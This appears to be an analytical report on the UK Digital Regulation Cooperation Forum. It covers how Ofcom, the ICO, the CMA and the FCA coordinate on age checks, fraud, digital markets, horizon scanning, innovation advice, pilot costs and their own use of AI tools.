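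Ofcom and the ICO issued their first joint statement on online safety and data protection in November 2022, while the Online Safety Bill was still before Parliament. A second statement, in May 2024, explained how they would work together on matters of mutual interest. Their practical cooperation may have mattered more than this agreement on procedure, because Ofcom consulted the ICO throughout the drafting of its online safety codes, when they could still remove any conflict before it affected anyone. Outsiders cannot tell which conflicts, if any, they removed.

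Online safety and data protection rules are most in tension over age checks. Digital Policy Alert explains that the Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to use "highly effective" checks if they host pornography or certain other material harmful to children. Data protection law, however, allows a service to collect only the personal data it needs.

A site that has to keep out under-18s needs to know only whether each visitor is 18 or over. Comparing a passport with a selfie is reliable, but it also gives the site the visitor's name, date of birth and picture, which could do real damage if they leaked alongside a record of the visit. Asking visitors to tick a box collects almost no data, but any child can tick it. Software that estimates age from a face needs no name, but it can misjudge people close to 18.

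Ofcom and the ICO planned a third joint statement, on managing risks to children, for autumn 2025. On 25 March 2026, the ICO (2026) announced a joint statement on age assurance, the general term for checks on users' ages. This was apparently the planned statement, some months late. A commentary by the law firm RPC, *Ofcom and ICO joint statement on age assurance*, describes it as building on the 2022 and 2024 statements.

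The ICO and Ofcom agreed that self-declaration, such as ticking a box, is not enough on its own to keep out underage users. They also confirmed that a service may process personal data to check ages if its method is lawful, "necessary" and "proportionate to your risks", as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO and Ofcom*. A company can no longer use privacy to justify having no effective age check, or child safety to justify collecting any data it likes.

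Within those limits, much of the balancing between safety and privacy is left to companies, and the ICO and Ofcom may judge the same choice differently. The law firm Burges Salmon advises services to record why they chose a method and how it balances the two, and to expect questions from either regulator.

Data protection law can also require age checks, which narrows its conflict with online safety rules. A service cannot give children's data extra protection if it does not know which users are children. Biometric Update reported that the ICO had acted against the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur over inadequate age checks and unlawful use of children's data.

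It is too early to tell whether the statement has changed what companies do. Ofcom published a report on age checks in July 2026, but it covers the measures that 32 pornography, dating and social media services had in place in the second half of 2025 (Miah and Littlewood, 2026, in *Online Safety*).

### Fraud and website design

Online fraud concerns both the FCA and Ofcom. In research for Ofcom, 87% of adult internet users said they had seen something online that they believed was a scam. The two regulators held an internal webinar in September 2024 and published an article that November on their cooperation so far and their next plans. For 2025/26, they said the FCA's expertise would inform Ofcom's code of practice on fraudulent advertising, which would give platforms guidance that the article did not.

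In the same month, the ICO issued its own advice for banks, telecoms firms and platforms that wanted to know when they could share personal data to stop fraud. It said that data protection law does not prevent this if they share the data responsibly, fairly and proportionately.

The CMA and ICO have less to reconcile on online choice architecture. A consent banner with a large "accept" button and a refusal option hidden two menus deep may both mislead consumers and fail to obtain valid consent. In August 2023 the two regulators published a paper on design practices that may concern them both, with joint expectations for firms. In the 2025/26 workplan, all four members committed to review where their rules on design overlap, work towards more consistent definitions and explore joint tools to help users make choices. Ofcom had pointed out that several regulators could overload people with extra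 choices if they did not coordinate such tools.

### Consultation under the digital markets regime

The CMA can designate the most powerful digital firms as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for their conduct. These rules could easily affect other regulators' work. For instance, if the CMA required a company to open its data to competitors, the ICO would want to know how people's information would stay safe.

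Here, unlike in the DRCF's voluntary projects, the CMA has a legal duty to consult another regulator when it considers that its plans are likely to affect certain of that regulator's functions. The CMA has signed memorandums of understanding with the other three members on how this will work, and the four meet regularly to discuss forthcoming issues.

In the first investigations, the CMA worked with Ofcom on how Google's search service affects news publishers, and with the FCA on digital wallets in Apple's and Google's mobile systems. It has since moved from investigation to remedies. The CMA's case page *Google's mobile platform* records a final decision in October 2025 and, in April 2026, final commitments from Google on how it reviews and ranks apps and uses data. Under the duty, the CMA must hear from the other regulators before it acts, but it decides whether the duty applies and what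 to do with their advice.

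## Horizon scanning, advice to innovators and regulators' own skills

The DRCF also works on issues its members do not have to decide yet. It looks for these issues by studying new technologies and talking to the companies that build them.

### How the forum studies new technologies

Horizon scanning projects usually end with a paper. One topic for 2024/25 was synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that software generates or alters. The DRCF discussed it with experts from industry, universities, civil society, government and other regulators, and published a paper in November 2024. According to the DRCF's list of papers, the paper looked three to five years ahead and covered useful applications and risks such as disinformation. In March 2025 the DRCF held an event in Salford on synthetic media, digital identity and quantum technologies.

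| Year | Topics | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | Metaverse (shared virtual worlds), Web3 (online services built on blockchains) | Web3, February 2023 |
| 2023/24 | Digital identity, virtual environments, quantum technologies | Quantum, August 2023; virtual environments, December 2023 |
| 2024/25 | Synthetic media, digital identity, quantum technologies, super-apps, open finance | Digital identity, July 2024; synthetic media, November 2024; quantum update, December 2024 |
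| 2025/26 | Agentic AI, Smart Data (secure sharing of customers' data with authorised firms), cybersecurity | Open finance and Smart Data, July 2025; agentic AI, March 2026 |

The DRCF first chose fashionable topics for its horizon scanning. Six months after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to promote the metaverse, the DRCF planned expert symposiums on the metaverse and Web3. It did not list generative AI among its topics. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two months before the Web3 paper came out. The DRCF took up generative AI in 2023/24, mainly through its algorithms project, and its horizon-scanning work covered the subject a year later with synthetic media.

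Few people in April 2022 expected a chatbot to matter so much so soon, so it would be harsh to blame the regulators for failing to predict it. But they could have replaced a topic mid-year.

All three topics for 2025/26 had come up often in responses to the call for input. People who answer these calls tend to name technologies they already sell, use or worry about. That keeps the work relevant, but it makes the forum less likely to find something that few people have noticed. The process is also slow. The paper on agentic AI appeared 17 months after the call opened.

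Even so, agentic AI was a well-timed choice. On 30 October 2026 the members published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In a joint letter to ministers dated 16 November, the four regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market, according to the DRCF (2026). The March paper was expressly not policy, so the regulators moved from exploring the subject to stating expectations in less than eight months. They might have done this without the paper, because agents were becoming more widely available, but by then they had already studied where their remits met.

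Through its work on quantum technologies, the DRCF also contributed to a review by the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises the government. The DRCF says its contribution informed the launch of a new regulators' forum on quantum technologies.

### How the AI and Digital Hub worked

The DRCF's AI and Digital Hub gave companies free advice on questions that involved more than one member regulator. The consultancy EY Seren had studied what innovators needed and recommended a single point of contact offering clear, practical help. The DRCF published a summary of research on the subject in October 2023 and launched the Hub as a government-funded pilot in April 2024.

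Companies of any size could apply, and questions did not have to be about AI. An applicant needed a new or adapted approach that used AI or digital technology, could benefit the public or the economy, and fell within the remits of at least two members. The process had five steps:

1. The company described its product and its regulatory problem.
2. Specialists from the regulators helped the company refine its question. They added more of this early contact as the pilot went on.
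3. One regulator led the drafting of a response, with contributions from the others involved.
4. Each of those regulators approved the draft through its own internal procedure.
5. The company received the advice, and the DRCF could publish an anonymous case study for others to use.

The advice was informal and non-binding. The regulators told a company how they thought the rules applied, but they did not approve the product, and the company remained responsible for complying with the law.

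One published case study concerns AI and online health forums, where data protection, online safety and consumer law all apply. If a company running such a forum wanted to use AI to summarise members' posts about a medicine, the ICO would ask whether it may use this information, because data protection law gives health data extra protection. Ofcom would ask how the company deals with illegal posts, such as those encouraging suicide. The CMA would be concerned if the company advertised the summaries as medical advice when they only reported members' opinions.

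These answers affect each other. If the company scanned every post to find dangerous ones, it would process more health data. Three separate letters from regulators could each be correct and still leave the company unsure how much to scan, and a joint answer would be most useful here.

Other published cases covered adverts for financial products, age checks, and requests to move personal data from one company to another.

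### What the pilot achieved and cost

The DRCF first reported that the Hub had helped 17 organisations and would produce nine case studies. Its October 2025 paper, *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support*, gives the final figures as 20 organisations and eight case studies. The paper drew on an independent evaluation by the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES).

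The Hub received 30 applications. It gave full responses to nine organisations and partial help to 11. The other ten applications did not meet the criteria or did not proceed for other reasons, such as the applicant losing touch.

Companies that received help said they understood the rules better and had saved time and money. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing the regulatory requirements. Another made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. The evidence for these benefits comes from a small group of companies commenting on a free service.

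Successful applicants waited 93 to 169 days for advice, or about 13 to 24 weeks, against a target of eight weeks. The DRCF attributed the delays to factors including differences in how the regulators approved advice, policy guidance still in development, and difficulty arranging meetings with applicants.

The pilot cost £1,269,248, including £256,009 to set it up. That is about £63,000 for each organisation helped, or £141,000 for each full response. An established service should cost less, because these averages include set-up and evaluation, but staff costs in the pilot year alone came to £803,498, or about £40,000 for each organisation helped. The case studies may also help companies that never applied.

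Demand for the Hub was low considering how much the DRCF promoted it. Its staff took part in almost 70 events to publicise the service. The forum's highlights for 2024/25 included 3.1 million LinkedIn impressions from a marketing campaign by the agency 23Red, or roughly 100,000 for every application.

CSES thought the Hub would have benefited from recognising the value of continuous promotion earlier. The entry criteria may have been a bigger obstacle, because companies had to understand part of their problem before they could get help with it. The evaluation found that some applicants did not know the rules well enough to know what to ask, while others struggled to frame a question that involved several regulators.

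The most important finding is that the regulators, which had different attitudes to risk, found it hard to agree on the wording of advice where their remits met. The DRCF acknowledged that it was still working towards "fully cohesive responses". Companies could already ask each regulator separately, so the Hub's main purpose was to give a coherent joint answer. The paper also reports that staff became more willing to share early drafts, which helped them find disagreements sooner. More practice might therefore have improved the advice, but the pilot ended after about a year.

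### From individual advice to themes

CSES recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly and adding other services, such as short, intensive projects on a single regulatory problem. It also suggested separating simple questions from complex ones and allowing more time for the complex ones.

In October 2025 the DRCF launched the Thematic Innovation Hub, the successor to its AI and Digital Hub, with agentic AI as the first theme. It held a call for input, a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. The DRCF had said that the new model would continue to offer informal advice, but its account of the first series, published on 10 April 2026, describes no individual advice to companies.

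The DRCF drew eight findings from its discussions with firms. The most specific were these:

- **Speed.** Agents act faster than companies can review what they do. Developers could release new abilities in stages and monitor them in real time.
- **Consent.** An agent may continue working after its user's wishes have changed. Permission could end with the task, so an agent that finds a mortgage would lose its authority once the user had secured one.
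- **Responsibility.** To settle who is liable when one company's agent works inside another's systems, firms suggested identity checks for agents, different levels of liability and a way to shut agents down.
- **Dependence.** Many products rely on a few AI developers, so a failure at one could affect many businesses. Firms wanted systems that work together so that smaller companies are not shut out.

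Firms also asked regulators to set duties according to an agent's autonomy and the risk in each setting, instead of applying the same rules to everything called "agentic". This makes sense, because an agent that sorts emails is less dangerous than one that moves money. It also suits companies that want lighter rules for their own products. Salesforce, which helps businesses deploy agents, was among the participants that praised the series. The regulators need to hear from such companies but should not treat these findings as a balanced view of what the public needs.

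The new approach reaches more companies for each hour of regulators' time, but a company cannot find out at a roundtable whether its own design is lawful. The pilot gave a few companies specific advice, while the thematic series gave regulators a broader understanding of one technology.

### A single library of guidance

The DRCF's digital library is meant to put the four regulators' rules and guidance in one place, and it could reach far more companies than either hub. According to the DRCF's *News & Events* page, the forum announced the project on 2 July 2025 and received £800,000 for it that September.

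*Help shape the future of digital regulation*, an undated DRCF notice that appeared after the thematic hub's launch, described the library as a prototype and asked innovators to test it. The DRCF's short summaries of its 2025/26 annual report and 2026/27 workplan do not mention the library.

The library's budget is almost two-thirds of the cost of the Hub pilot. However, serving an extra reader costs almost nothing, while each new Hub case took months of specialists' time. The library could also help companies that do not know which regulators to ask, provided they can search it in ordinary language. For example, a search for "health forum" would need to find guidance on illegal posts as well as on medical data.

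However, a library cannot resolve disagreements between pieces of guidance. If the ICO and Ofcom have not said how much scanning a forum may do, putting their pages side by side will only make that gap easier to see. Adding the Hub's case studies would be useful because they deal with particular combinations of rules.

### Sharing staff and skills

In 2021 the regulators considered sharing scarce digital specialists through secondments, teams working in one place, a shared centre of excellence and joint recruitment. Of these, only secondments appear in the DRCF's account of its skills work in 2024/25.

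The secondments are part of a graduate scheme that places people with another member regulator or in the DRCF itself. A webinar programme had more than 1,000 attendees over the year. In one webinar the FCA explained its Consumer Duty, and in others the Equality and Human Rights Commission covered public bodies' equality duties when they adopt AI. The DRCF and the UK Regulators' Network, a wider group of regulators, had just launched a digital skills mentoring scheme with 37 participants. For 2025/26 the DRCF added two British Academy research fellows, who were to join it for a year.

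Webinars are an inexpensive way to teach staff what other regulators do, and an FCA supervisor who has heard from the ICO is more likely to spot a data protection problem. But webinars do not train people to examine a company's code. The shared centre and joint recruitment addressed that need more directly, since four regulators hiring separately from the same few engineers may bid against each other. Graduates on secondment may eventually help, if they stay in regulation.

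The forum also planned to review the laws and working practices that govern how its members exchange data. This could matter more than another training course, because a specialist at one regulator can give another only limited help if the law prevents both from seeing the same evidence.

### Regulators' own use of AI

All four regulators have given their staff AI tools for everyday work, and they use the DRCF to compare what they have learned. In 2024/25, the forum sorted the regulators' uses of generative AI into three stages from the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan: "scan" for possible tools, "pilot" the promising ones and "scale" those that work.

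On 24 June 2026 the DRCF (2026) published lessons from six sessions held over the previous year. These covered how to govern AI tools, write instructions for them, test them and use them to find harmful website designs.

The clearest results came from the CMA, which built an AI agent that goes through a website as a shopper would and records what happens. If a theatre advertises a £40 ticket and adds a compulsory £6 fee on the last page, the agent can record both prices. It can repeat the check on many more websites than staff could visit. The CMA used this work to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to another 100.

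The FCA tried something similar for "sludge", meaning obstacles such as a needlessly difficult cancellation process. Staff usually check for these by clicking through a website themselves. In the FCA's pilot, language models simulated different customers and completed many checks quickly. But they sometimes misread web pages and needed careful instructions to give consistent results, so people still had to review their findings.

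Another member used AI to process forms and free-text attachments. Its system searches a collection of approved documents, then gives the relevant passages to the language model along with the question. This makes invented answers less likely but still possible.

Several regulators have also developed ways to test a tool before using it widely. They ask it questions, compare its answers with reference answers and pass or fail it on criteria such as accuracy. The DRCF found that the test material takes a long time to prepare and that the method works best when the requirements are easy to state. The method will therefore work better for checking whether a tool has found the right clause in a contract than for checking whether it has correctly judged if the clause is unfair.

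Sharing this experience should save money, because the tools the members were building had what the DRCF called "significant commonalities". For instance, the CMA's shopping agent and the FCA's simulated customers both have to navigate unfamiliar websites. The published lessons mention shared collections of instructions, but include no example of one regulator adopting another's tool and no figure for the savings. The CMA's investigations show that its own tool is useful, but not how much the cooperation contributed.

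The DRCF plans a Research Lab for 2026/27 to coordinate its members' research agendas and support a yearly programme of research. If Ofcom and the FCA both intended to survey people about online scams, for example, they could agree on one set of questions and share the cost. Members have already commissioned joint research on individual topics such as generative AI. With the Lab, they could look for these opportunities every year, before each regulator has settled its own plans. This is a more modest idea than the 2021 centre of excellence, because regulators can coordinate research without pooling their specialists.
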